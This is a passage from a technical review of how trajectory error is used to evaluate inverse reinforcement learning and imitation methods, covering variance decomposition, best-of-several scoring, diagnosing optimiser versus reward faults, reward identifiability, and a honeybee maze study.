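The error also depends on how the surrounding traffic is simulated. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned rewards for drivers on US Highway 101. In their main test, the other cars followed their recorded paths unless the simulated car got in their way. The average error was 2.07 m for rewards learned separately for each driver and 2.68 m for one reward shared by all. When they kept the same rewards but replaced the recordings of the other cars with forecasts, the errors rose to 2.32 m and 2.72 m.

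Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, found a similar dependence in closed-loop tests. Their realism score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the recorded human driving is more probable under the simulated driving. When the other cars replayed their recordings instead of running the learned policy, the tested car reached its goal less often but had a higher realism score. Wang and colleagues also reported displacement error, but they recommend reading it in closed-loop tests as a measure of similarity, not accuracy.

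### What the squared error adds up

People vary even when they start from the same place, and many learned policies act partly at random. Let X be the position at some moment in a randomly chosen human recording, and Y the position at the same moment in a randomly chosen rollout from the same start. Write μ_H and μ_P for the average human and policy positions. The difference between X and Y splits into three parts:

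Y − X = (Y − μ_P) + (μ_P − μ_H) − (X − μ_H)

Now square both sides and take the average. The first and last parts average to zero and are independent of each other, so all the products between different parts disappear. What remains is

E‖Y − X‖² = ‖μ_P − μ_H‖² + Var(Y) + Var(X)

Here Var is the average squared distance of a set of positions from their mean. The expected squared error is therefore the squared gap between the two average paths, plus the policy's variance, plus the human variance. Averaging over time steps doesn't change the form of the result. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ReRead*, derive the same decomposition for a robot's actions, and *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a lemma about the average squared distance between any two random variables.

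Every policy's mean squared error includes the human variance, so the lowest possible error equals that variance, and a policy reaches it by following the average human path every time. An exact copy of human behaviour has the same average path but adds its own variance, which doubles the error and raises the RMSE by 41%. According to *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019), "a perfect policy would have RMSE values close to 0". If a perfect policy is one that drives as people do, this is true only when people in the same situation all drive in nearly the same way.

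*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* uses one rollout per recorded trajectory, because further rollouts made no significant difference to the overall RMSE. The formula shows why one would expect this with many recordings, since averaging the scores of more rollouts makes the estimate steadier but doesn't change its expected value.

Averaging the rollouts themselves before scoring them removes most of the policy's variance. Su and colleagues found an average error of 20.48 for single predictions (in units of 10⁻⁴) and a variance of 0.86 between predictions. Averaging six predictions should remove five-sixths of that variance and leave an error of 19.76, which is exactly what they measured. The gain was small because their policy varied little.

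Averaging the human recordings removes human variance in the same way. Berret and colleagues averaged their recordings in the 2011 reaching study, so their errors would have been larger if measured against individual trials.

### Walking into the obstacle

Suppose people walk towards an obstacle in the middle of a corridor. Half of them pass 1 m to the left of its centre and half pass 1 m to the right. The average human position is then the obstacle itself, and the human variance is 1 m². These are the expected errors of three policies at the moment of passing:

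| Policy | Mean squared error | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight into the obstacle | 1 m² | 1 m |
| Always pass on the left | 2 m² | 1 m |
| Pass left or right at random, as people do | 2 m² | 1 m |

The random policy is on the same side as the recorded person half the time, with no error, and on the opposite side half the time, with a squared error of 4 m², so its mean squared error is 2 m². The policy that walks into the obstacle has a lower error because it is never more than 1 m from the recorded person, which keeps its squared error at or below 1 m².

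Without squaring, the three policies tie. If 60% of people pass on the left, the two measures rank the policies differently. Always passing on the left has a mean distance of 0.8 m, against 1 m for walking into the obstacle, but its mean squared error is 1.6 m², against 1 m². Squaring penalises the 2 m misses so heavily that walking into the obstacle scores better than always passing on the more popular side.

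A policy computed from a sensible reward wouldn't walk into the obstacle, so its error would be higher. The danger is greater if the error is also the training objective. A bilevel search that fits one set of weights to all these recordings at once can reduce the error by giving less weight to keeping clear of obstacles, because passing at 0.5 m has an error of 1.25 m², compared with 2 m² for passing at 1 m.

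### Policies that vary on purpose

Maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used method, assumes that people choose a trajectory with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the trajectory's total reward. People are more likely to choose trajectories with higher reward, but sometimes choose worse ones. The resulting policy is meant to vary as people do, and squared error penalises this variation.

Suppose a person's fingertip lands around a target with a standard deviation of 3 cm, measured along a line, and a learned reward reproduces this spread exactly. The human variance and the policy variance are both 9 cm², so the expected squared error is 18 cm². Multiplying the reward by nine keeps the trajectories in the same order but makes the policy choose the best ones more consistently. Its standard deviation shrinks to 1 cm and the expected squared error falls to 10 cm². If the policy always takes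 the single best trajectory, the error is 9 cm², so the reward that describes the person correctly has the worst score of the three.

Many researchers therefore score only the most probable trajectory, or report more than one figure. Rosbach and colleagues averaged the distance over all of the planner's candidate plans, about 4,000 at each step, weighting each plan by its probability under the reward. During training this average fell by 54% on curvy roads and 44% on straight ones. They also measured the distance of the single best plan on separate test roads. Rewards learned from a random start reduced that distance by 43% on curves and 73% on straight roads. Learning helped more on curves by the first measure and more on straight roads by the second, although the difference between the training and test roads may explain some of this.

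### The best of several attempts

According to *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022), researchers compare models that produce one trajectory with models that produce many by scoring only the most accurate trajectory from each model. The resulting scores are usually called minADE and minFDE.

Huang and colleagues used a version of this. For each five-second scene they generated about 30 candidate trajectories, covering the available lanes and a range of final speeds, and used the learned reward to give each one a probability. They then took the three most probable candidates and measured the distance from the human driver's final position to the nearest of the three. They called this figure "human likeness", although lower values are better, and they did not square it. The averages for 100 drivers were:

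| Model | Trajectories allowed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each driver | 3 | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 3 | 2.68 m |
| Standard rules for following and changing lanes | 1 | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 1 | 4.99 m |

The comparison between the two kinds of reward is fair, since both had three attempts. A shared reward has to fit drivers with different habits, which adds to its error. The last two rows had fewer attempts, so comparing them with the rewards is unfair. The candidates' final speeds were 1 m/s apart, which puts neighbouring endpoints in the same lane about 2.5 m apart. If the top-ranked candidate is 2.5 m short and its neighbour is also among the top three, the error drops from 2.5 m to zero. Some of the rewards' advantage of roughly 2 m may therefore come from the extra attempts.

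Papers don't always make clear which rule the researchers applied. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning*, studied left turns across oncoming traffic. They define their measure in words as the average final error of the n most probable trajectories, but their formula takes the smallest of the n errors and divides it by n. These definitions can give very different results, so it is hard to know what their errors of 0.39 m and 0.26 m mean.

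A model can do well without predicting anything if it is allowed enough attempts. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) lists the usual numbers of attempts, which range from 5 on one driving benchmark to 20 on older pedestrian datasets. *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2022) took each pedestrian's last observed velocity and drew 20 evenly spread paths from it. These paths matched or beat leading models on the best-of-20 measure, although their collisions showed that the method was a poor predictor.

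Best-of-several scoring corrects the bias in the obstacle example. If the policy that copies people gets three attempts, all three are on the wrong side only one time in eight, so its expected squared error falls from 2 m² to 0.5 m². The policy that walks into the obstacle stays at 1 m². But this scoring also lets a policy score well if it sometimes walks into the obstacle, as long as another attempt is good. One measure described in *UniTraj* (2024) limits this by adding a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model assigned to its best trajectory.

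The choice can also reverse a ranking with real data. In *Multi-Predictor Fusion* (2023), a simple rule-based predictor had the lowest average displacement errors, but higher errors than the other models when only the best attempt counted.

### What to compare the error with

These defects are small when a task is short and people do it in one way, with little variation. The reaches to a bar, for example, were quick and mostly consistent, so the average reach was plausible. But on a highway, if one driver stays in lane and another changes lanes, their average trajectory straddles the line.

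The most useful baseline is the error between two people, or between two trials by one person, from the same start. By the formula above, its expected value is twice the human variance, which is also the expected error of a policy that copies human behaviour perfectly. The 7° error that Mehrdad and colleagues found on held-out reaches would be excellent if two of the person's own reaches typically differed by 7°, and mediocre if they differed by 2°. An error well below the human-to-human baseline means the policy varies less than people do, and it may be following an average path that nobody takes. In the corridor, for example, the policy that hits the obstacle has an error of 1 m², while the human-to-human error is 2 m².

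With repeated recordings, an analyst can also estimate the gap between the average paths separately. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explains how to do this for two random policies. The squared difference between two sample averages is too high, on average, by the sum of the variances of those averages. The analyst can estimate this excess from the data and subtract it. With ten human trials and ten rollouts, each with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the excess is 1.8 cm². The corrected figure no longer penalises a policy for varying, even when the variation is of the wrong kind. In the corridor it is zero both for the perfect copy and for the policy that hits the obstacle, which is a reason to compare whole distributions as well.

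Repeated trials are easy to collect in a laboratory but rare on the road, where no two situations are quite the same. Indirect evidence suggests that human variation accounts for much of the error in driving studies. Kesting and Treiber found errors of 11% to 29%. After testing the parameters from each drive on the other drives, they concluded that a large part of the error came from individual drivers changing their behaviour over time. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) reports errors of 8.3% to 12.5% for fits to single drivers and 12.8% to 32.4% for fits to several drivers together, and attributes the increase to differences between drivers.

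Simple baselines show how much of a good score comes from the task being easy. On Wang and colleagues' realism score, random driving in Singapore scored 0.41, constant velocity scored 0.61, and a replay of human driving, limited to the same coarse set of actions as the policies, scored 0.81. Their own policies scored about 0.76 to 0.77, much closer to the human replay than to constant velocity. Without the limit on actions, human driving scored 0.86 in Singapore and 0.83 in Boston. Because of this difference, Wang and colleagues warn against comparing scores between cities.

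For displacement errors, *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes that leading models often differ by only a few centimetres and that simple linear models can do surprisingly well. The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. The 73% improvement that Rosbach and colleagues found on straight roads was for rewards learned from a random start. When they started from weights an expert had tuned by hand, learning reduced the distance by 22% on straight roads and only 4% on curves.

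Reporting errors separately for each kind of situation prevents easy cases from hiding hard ones. The rule-based predictor in *Multi-Predictor Fusion* did well in most scenes but badly in a distinct group, and its good average concealed the poor results. *UniTraj* groups scenes by type of manoeuvre and by difficulty, which it measures as the final error of a linear Kalman filter, used here to extrapolate the vehicle's recent motion.

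Separate reporting can also reduce the human variance within each group. If everyone who passes the obstacle on the left is heading for a door on the left, and the policy is given each person's destination, the variance within each group is zero and walking into the obstacle no longer lowers the error. The grouping has to use information that the policy would actually have. Liu and colleagues reported separate errors for drivers who turned first and drivers who gave way, and generated candidate trajectories separately for each decision. Their errors therefore measure how well the method predicts a left turn when the driver's decision is given as an input.

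## When the match is poor, is the reward at fault?

A policy can move quite differently from a person even when its reward function is correct, because the trajectory error also depends on the optimiser, the model of the body or vehicle and its surroundings, and the recording used for comparison. A fault in any of these can raise the error. The reward is at fault only if its weights or its list of features are wrong, for example because the list leaves out something that people care about.

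### How a correct reward can produce a large error

Suppose that, in the earlier corridor with an obstacle in the middle, a person prefers to pass on the left and the learned reward reflects this. Many optimisers start from a rough path and keep making small changes that raise the reward. If the rough path goes to the right of the obstacle, every small step to the left brings it closer to the obstacle and lowers the reward, so the optimiser stays on the right and the policy's path is 2 m from the person's.

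A wrong model of the vehicle can also make the match poor when the reward is right. Suppose a driver likes to brake as late and as hard as possible before a stop line. At 20 m/s, in a car that can brake at 5 m/s², the driver starts braking 40 m before the line. If the analyst's model assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s², a policy with exactly the same preference starts braking 25 m before the line, and at one point it is 3.75 m ahead of the driver. Errors about the surroundings matter too, which is why the errors Huang and colleagues measured rose when they replaced the recordings of other cars with forecasts.

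Noise in the test recordings adds to the error directly. If the recorded joint angle is typically off by 3° and the policy reproduces the real movement perfectly, the RMSE is still 3°. (A person's natural variation between trials sets a similar floor.)

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, criticise the common practice of judging a learned reward by training a policy on it and examining the rollouts. One of their objections is that this can produce false negatives, where the reward matches what people want but looks bad because reinforcement learning failed to optimise it.

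Their own results contain a likely example. They trained policies to steer a point around a wall to a goal, and scored each policy by the true reward, which they knew. In one version of the maze, policies trained on the true reward scored −6.59 on average over nine training runs, while policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons between trajectories scored −5.04. Unless the difference is due to chance, the best possible score is at least −5.04, so the policies trained on the true reward fell at least 1.55 short of it on average. Anyone who judged the two rewards by these rollouts would have preferred the learned one to the true one.

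The choice of policy can also hide a bad reward. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together. In the original maze, the resulting policies scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as policies trained on the true reward (−5.19). But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the situations the first policies visited, but not for those a new policy encounters while learning.

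### Scoring both trajectories under the learned reward

An engineer can often distinguish a failing optimiser from a faulty reward by calculating the total reward of the human's trajectory and the policy's, using the same reward function, and checking which is higher. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test. His example is a computer-controlled helicopter that lands with its engine off, but more roughly than a human pilot would.

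Suppose the learned reward gives the human trajectory a score of −12 and the policy's trajectory −15. The reward correctly ranks the human trajectory higher, so the optimiser missed a better trajectory. If the policy's trajectory scores −9 instead, improving the optimiser cannot help, because it could only lead to trajectories that score −9 or higher, which excludes the human one. In that case the reward, or the dynamics assumed in calculating it, gives a higher score to behaviour that is not human.

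The first result doesn't show that the reward is correct. A better optimiser might find a trajectory that scores −9 and looks even less human, so the analyst should repeat the test after fixing the optimiser. Ng also recommends applying the test to every error in a set of examples instead of just one. If the scoring function causes 95% of the errors and the search causes 5%, a perfect search would remove only about 5% of them.

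The test works only if, among other conditions, the simulated body or vehicle can follow the human trajectory. If a real car has better brakes than the simulated one, the driver's late braking might score −12 when the simulated car can score at most −15. The test would then wrongly indicate that the optimiser had failed, even if it had reached −15.

Noise can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a camera records a fingertip's position 100 times a second, with independent errors of about 1 mm. Calculating acceleration from neighbouring positions then gives errors of about 24 m/s², more than twice the acceleration due to gravity. A reward that penalises acceleration would give the unfiltered human trajectory a very poor score, and the reward would appear to be at fault. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (Rebula, Schaal and colleagues, 2021) suggests dealing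 with very poor recordings by first finding the closest trajectory that the model can carry out. The paper proposes this for learning a reward, but it would also make the scores easier to compare.

Scores also vary by chance from trial to trial, so the analyst should average them over many human trials and many rollouts from the same start. A policy designed to act partly at random, as in maximum-entropy IRL, is expected to earn less than the maximum reward, so its average of −15 may not be a failure. Scoring its most probable trajectory is fairer.

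Finally, Ng assumes that the human trajectory is better than the policy's, though not necessarily the best possible. Anyone can see which of two helicopter landings is rougher, but a trajectory error shows only that two trajectories differ, not which is better. Even under a correct reward, a perfect optimiser would outscore a person who makes mistakes. A human score of −12 against the policy's −9 is therefore stronger evidence against the reward if even the person's best trials score well below −9.

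### Noise and wrong models in simulation

Researchers can measure how much these problems matter by simulating a person whose reward they know. Bečanović and colleagues did this for reaching in 2024. They calculated the optimal 1.2-second reach of a two-joint arm under known weights on five cost functions, then added random noise to the joint angles, using eleven levels for each joint from 0.1° to 10°. They learned the weights from one noisy reach at a time, using a faster version of the bilevel search. This version still minimises the squared distance to the recording, but it adjusts the weights and the movement together instead of solving for a new movement at every step. It took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 seconds for an ordinary bilevel search.

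The trajectory error grew in proportion to the noise, but few noise levels caused a large error in the weights. The median trajectory error was 2.37°, in a case with noise of about 2.5° on one joint and 0.1° on the other. The paper's text describes this as the distance from the noise-free reach, but a figure caption describes it as the distance from the noisy reach. If the caption is right, the true weights would have produced about the same error. Bečanović and colleagues call their results preliminary because they used only one simulated movement.

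Noise does more harm to slope-based methods, such as the one Johnson and colleagues proposed. *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* examines such methods in simulations with different noise levels. Bečanović and colleagues cite it as showing that noise of only 0.1° leads to large errors in both weights and trajectories. The learned reward is then wrong, even if the list of costs is right. Bečanović and colleagues add that researchers who use these methods rarely solve for the movement again to see whether it fits the recording.

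Rebula and colleagues tested several imperfections on a simulated walker made up of a torso, two thighs and two shanks. The walker minimised a weighted sum of knee torque, hip torque and changes in torque, and the learning method saw a single step. Under ideal conditions, it recovered the weights with an average error of less than 1%. The researchers then introduced one problem at a time:

| Problem | Trajectory error | Error in the weights |
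|---|---|---|
| Noise of 5% in the recording | Highest of the four | Lowest of the four |
| Legs 10% too heavy in the model | High | In between |
| Walking speed 10% too high in the model | High | In between |
| Three irrelevant costs on the list | About a tenth of the others | Highest of the four |

Trajectory error alone would lead one to trust the reward learned from noisy data least and the reward learned with irrelevant costs most, when the reverse is correct. Rebula and colleagues suggest that noise had little effect on the weights because a real walker could not carry out the noisy movement, and an early step in their method probably smooths the noise away. The method still identified the most important cost when the leg mass or speed was wrong. These results are for small imperfections in one simple model, and Rebula and colleagues recommend repeating the check for each new model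 and behaviour.

Their test under ideal conditions is worth repeating before analysing human recordings. If an optimiser and a learning method cannot reproduce a simulated movement whose reward is known, a large error on human data is weak evidence that the reward is wrong.

### Could any weights fit the movement?

If the optimiser and the model seem sound, the features may be the problem. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, show how to check whether a list of candidate costs could explain a recorded movement under any weights. Their method applies to convex costs, which are bowl-shaped, so a point where the slope is zero is the lowest point. A recorded movement y is then optimal for some weights if those weights make the slopes of the costs cancel out:

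w₁∇f₁(y) + w₂∇f₂(y) + … + wₖ∇fₖ(y) = 0

Here f₁ to fₖ are the candidate costs and ∇ is the slope. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If there are limits on the movement, the equation has extra terms for them. Since the movement is already known, a computer only has to look for the weights, and it can quickly find out whether any satisfy the equation.

In the earlier example of the hand on a 10 cm line, with costs of (10 − x)² and x², weights of 0.7 and 0.3 pass this test at 7 cm. At 12 cm the slopes are 4 and 24. Both are positive, so no permitted weights can make them cancel, and the analyst knows without running a search that the list of costs is inadequate for this movement.

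Real recordings almost never pass this test exactly, partly because of measurement error. Measured hip angles, for instance, can be several degrees off during walking. A more useful measure is the distance from the recording to the nearest movement that is optimal under some weights. For the hand at 12 cm, this distance is 2 cm. A bilevel search looks for the same minimum, but it may stop too early and return a distance that is too large. Bečanović and colleagues therefore also solve an easier version of the problem whose answer is never larger than the true minimum. If even this lower bound is larger than the error the analyst can accept, no weighting of the list will fit the recording closely enough, however good the optimiser is.

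They tried this on 100 noisy copies of a point in a plane, with five candidate costs. The average distances were:

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 3.78 |
| True minimum | 4.09 |
| Bilevel search | 4.09 |
| Slope-based method | 6.98 |

The slope-based method made the fit look much worse than it had to. The candidate costs account for 4.09 of the 6.98 mismatch, and the method accounts for the other 2.89.

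The lower bound is difficult to calculate for a real arm, because the method requires convex, quadratic costs and problems of moderate size. The usual alternative is to run several searches and keep the lowest error. Dahmani and colleagues ran two searches on their fifth reach, with errors of 8.7° and 19.9°, and thought that their list of costs probably caused the poor fit. But both searches used the same list and the same arm model, so at least 11.2° of the larger error came from the search. The remaining 8.7° could be due to the list, the arm model or a search that still stopped too early. Even a lower bound would not separate the effect of the list from that of the arm model, since the arm model also determines which movements are optimal.

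### Adding features until the error falls

Adding a feature, the natural response to an inadequate list, can never raise the lowest possible error on the training recordings, because the search can give the new feature a weight of zero. The same problem affects R², the share of variation that a regression explains, which doesn't fall when an analyst adds a predictor, even one made of random numbers. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, propose a similar measure of fit for problems with linear costs. It also runs from 0 to 1, and it never falls when the problem gains a decision variable with its own cost.

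Suppose the analyst explains the hand that stopped at 12 cm by adding a cost, (15 − x)², on the distance to a mark at 15 cm. Weights of 0.6 on the distance to 10 cm and 0.4 on the distance to 15 cm then give an error of zero. A mark at 20 cm works equally well, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The perfect fit is no evidence that the person cared about either mark, and the hand may have slipped.

The walking simulations are a less artificial example. When the three true costs had equal weights and the list also included irrelevant costs, Rebula and colleagues found that their search had tried weights close to the correct ones. It then selected a different set, with substantial weight on the torso's angle and the height of the swinging foot, because that set gave a slightly lower trajectory error.

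Extra weights of any kind can have this effect, including the separate weights Mehrdad and colleagues used for each phase of a reach. Errors on held-out trials help catch weights that only fit noise. They are less useful when an irrelevant feature is closely correlated with a relevant one, since both may predict new trials equally well.

Rebula and colleagues suggest removing one cost at a time and relearning the weights under several conditions, such as different walking tasks. If removing a cost makes the weights much less consistent between conditions, that cost is probably useful. They also warn that a missing constraint can look like a preference. For example, someone on a treadmill has to keep up with the belt. If the model leaves out the belt, an analyst might add a feature for walking at exactly the belt's speed, and the error would fall even if the person would rather walk more slowly.

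## When the match is close, how far does it narrow down the reward?

A close match rules out rewards whose best policy would have behaved visibly differently in the situations tested, but infinitely many others remain. Some of these differ from the person's true reward only in ways that can never affect a choice, while others would lead to very different behaviour if the road, the goal or the penalty for effort changed.

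### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The extreme case is a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell acknowledged the problem in 2000, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the constant reward as a pathological example. The trajectory error for a constant reward depends entirely on how the optimiser breaks ties. An optimiser that starts its search from the recorded movement finds nothing to improve, so it returns the recording and the error is zero. If the analyst assumes that people act partly at random, a constant reward predicts that every action is equally likely, which recordings can usually rule out.

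Positive rescaling also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as in the earlier example of doubled weights. Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory of T steps, the added terms come to

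Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential appears with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, so the two cancel and only the terms for the first and last states remain (a telescoping sum). The policy doesn't affect the first term, and discounting shrinks the last towards zero as the trajectory gets longer.

Suppose a commuter crosses a bridge, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 10 on the bridge and 0 elsewhere. Driving onto the bridge in the first step adds 9 points. Driving off in the second step takes away 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the total is unchanged. But anyone who read the shaped reward literally would conclude that the commuter likes driving onto bridges and dislikes driving off them.

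Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. Gleave and colleagues explain that any addition that is not potential shaping will change the optimal policies for some reward and some dynamics.

The cancellation can fail in short movements that may end in any posture. If a reach lasts less than a second and the analyst applies no discount, shaping adds the potential of the final posture to the total. This acts as an extra reward for ending in that posture and can change the optimal movement.

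The last source of ambiguity is that recordings show no choices in places people never went. If a driver never mounts the pavement, a reward that deducts ten points for doing so fits as well as one that deducts ten thousand. Held-out trials from the same starting positions don't help much, because people avoid the same places in those too. Cao and colleagues also describe a cruder reward that is positive for whatever action the person takes in each state and zero for every other action, which reproduces the behaviour without explaining it.

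### What a fully known policy reveals

Theorists usually assume that the analyst knows the person's policy exactly in every state, which is more information than a set of recordings provides. They then ask what follows about the reward.

Cao and colleagues answer this for people who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is exactly one reward that makes π optimal and gives each state the value v:

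R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here λ is the size of the bonus, P(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum is over all next states. Since v can be anything, the policy gives no direct information about how much the person values one state over another.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. Suppose a gallery floor is divided into 100 squares, with five possible actions in each, so the reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each square must add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each square. Setting them all to zero gives the reward made from a behavioural clone, described earlier.

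In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what ambiguity about the reward remains under the three most common assumptions about behaviour: that people act optimally, that they choose actions with higher long-term value more often (Boltzmann rationality), or that they maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness (maximum causal entropy).

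Under Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and "S′-redistribution", which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Neither difference matters while the environment stays the same, because every reward that fits ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one.

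If people act optimally, their policy reveals less. It can show which policies are best but, except in trivial cases, not how the others rank. Even identifying the best policies requires the analyst to see every optimal action. If two routes to work are equally good and a commuter always takes the northern one, the recordings don't show that the southern one is just as good.

Redistribution becomes a problem when the dynamics change. Suppose waiting is worth 0.5, and a pedestrian who steps into the road crosses safely nine times in ten and otherwise has a near miss. Stepping out is worth 0.8 on average if the reward is 1 for a safe crossing and −1 for a near miss, or if it is 0 for a safe crossing and 8 for a near miss. The pedestrian therefore crosses under either reward. On a busier road, where half of all attempts end in a near miss, the first reward makes stepping out worth 0, so the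 pedestrian waits, while the second makes it worth 4, so the pedestrian still steps out.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Under any of the three assumptions, if the dynamics change, even slightly and in a single state, the original behaviour is compatible with rewards that differ as much as two rewards can in the new environment, as measured by a distance that ignores shaping and rescaling. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

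These worst-case results show that some rewards that fit will fail badly elsewhere, not that a particular learned reward will. An analyst who knows that near misses never earn points can rule out the reward function that gives points for them, but the match doesn't provide that knowledge.

### A slider and a blocked destination

The same problem appears in a task simple enough to solve by hand. A person pushes a slider along a track towards a mark at 10 cm and stops at 8 cm. Perhaps the person wants to reach the mark but also wants to save effort:

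effort cost = (x − 10)² + 0.25x²

Or perhaps the person simply likes to stop at 8 cm:

fixed-spot cost = (x − 8)²

Both costs are lowest at x = 8, so both reproduce the recording with zero error. If the mark moves to 20 cm, the effort cost becomes (x − 20)² + 0.25x², which is lowest at 16 cm, while the fixed-spot cost still predicts 8 cm. If the person then stops at 16 cm, the fixed-spot prediction has a squared error of 64 cm².

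More pushes towards the original mark would not have revealed the difference, because with the mark at 10 cm, the effort cost equals 1.25(x − 8)² + 20, which is the fixed-spot cost multiplied by 1.25 with a constant added.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the learned weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations should leave about a tenth of the error. But their measure of error counts each combination of weights according to how strongly it affects the fit. A combination that has no effect on behaviour adds nothing to the measured error, so it can stay wrong however many demonstrations the analyst collects.

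A short list of candidate costs can make the reward look better determined than it is. Suppose the analyst considers only distance from the mark, with weight 1, and distance travelled, with weight c. The predicted stopping point is then 10/(1 + c) cm. If the person stops between 7 and 9 cm, c must be between about 0.11 and 0.43. This range seems fairly precise, but it applies only if the person's cost is on the list, which leaves out the fixed-spot cost.

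Gleave and colleagues use an even simpler example to show how judging a reward by its rollouts can produce a false positive, where a wrong reward passes the test. An agent can go to A, B or C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there, as the user would want, and its trajectory error is zero in every trial. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

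### Honeybees in a maze

*Buzz, Choose, Forget* (Claeys, Kerjean and Loubes, 2026), a study of honeybees, includes a perfect match on real behaviour. The researchers recorded 80 bees in a Y-shaped maze, in five datasets of 16 bees. Each arm ended at an image of dots, for instance two on one side and four on the other. The image with more dots held sugar water and the other held bitter quinine. The sugar changed sides irregularly, and each bee made 22, 30 or 40 choices, depending on the dataset.

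The researchers compared eight standard imitation and reward-learning methods, a regression, and their own model, MAYA. On each trial, MAYA compares the bee's recent record of missed rewards with those of four simple learning strategies. It then follows the strategy whose record is closest.

The error in this study is based on how many choices a method copies wrongly, not on distance in the maze. The researchers keep a running count of the method's mistakes, square the count at each trial, and average the squares. If a method makes mistakes on the second and fourth of five trials, the running count is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and the error is 2. (The paper's worked example uses these numbers but gives 1.8, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) Early mistakes therefore raise the error far more than late ones. Over 40 trials, a single mistake gives an error of 1 if it comes first and 0.025 if it comes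 last.

| Method | Error, first dataset | Range over the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL | 0 | 0 |
| MAYA, best of three versions on the first dataset | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Regression on the bee's record | 3.0 | 1.4 to 8.0 |
| MAYA, other two versions | 4.2 and 6.7 | 1.3 to 10.3 |
| Behavioural cloning | 5.2 | 2.9 to 26.7 |
| DAgger (cloning with extra answers from the expert) | 22.8 | 9.7 to 25.8 |
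| Soft Q imitation (reward of 1 for demonstrated choices) | 26.2 | 9.8 to 26.2 |
| GAIL | 29.6 | 23.2 to 47.7 |
| Density-based reward (favours frequent choices) | 43.1 | 15.3 to 115.7 |
| Reward learned from comparisons of trajectories | 104 | 24.5 to 284 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 148.8 | 49.5 to 374 |

Flipping a coin on each of 40 trials would give an expected error of about 144, so the last method did no better than chance at copying the bees in the first dataset. The figure of 374 cannot be right as described, because it comes from the dataset with 30 choices per bee, where a method that got every choice wrong would score only 315.

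Adversarial IRL copied all 2,752 of the animal's choices. Claeys and colleagues don't expect this in general, but they do in a small, deterministic problem where the animal follows a simple and nearly deterministic strategy. There, the method can find a sequence of rewards whose optimal policy makes exactly the same choices as the animal.

This explanation seems incomplete. One image has two dots and the other has four, so a bee faces only two situations, more dots on the left or more on the right. A bee that is still learning will often choose differently on two trials that look the same, and no fixed rule based on the images alone can copy that. But the paper defines the state as the images together with the trial number. If adversarial IRL received the trial number, each trial was a new state, and a reward could favour left on trial 17 and right on trial 18. Such a reward can fit any series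 of choices, including random ones.

The paper also describes no held-out trials for the IRL methods, so the zero appears to show how well the method reproduced choices in its training data. MAYA had a harder task in one respect, because it had to predict each choice from the bee's earlier ones. Claeys and colleagues take the perfect score as evidence that adversarial IRL is accurate, but they consider it less useful than MAYA for studying how bees make decisions.

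The methods with the highest errors may have learned better rewards. According to Claeys and colleagues, maximum causal entropy IRL, the density-based method and the comparison-based method mostly learned to choose the correct image. Sugar was behind that image, so their rewards may be roughly right about what the bees wanted. Their policies matched the bees' behavior badly because they chose correctly from the start, while the bees had to learn.

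New trials could distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter could show three dots against five, or put the sugar behind the image with fewer dots. A reward tied to trial numbers would give no sensible prediction for either.

### Changing the task

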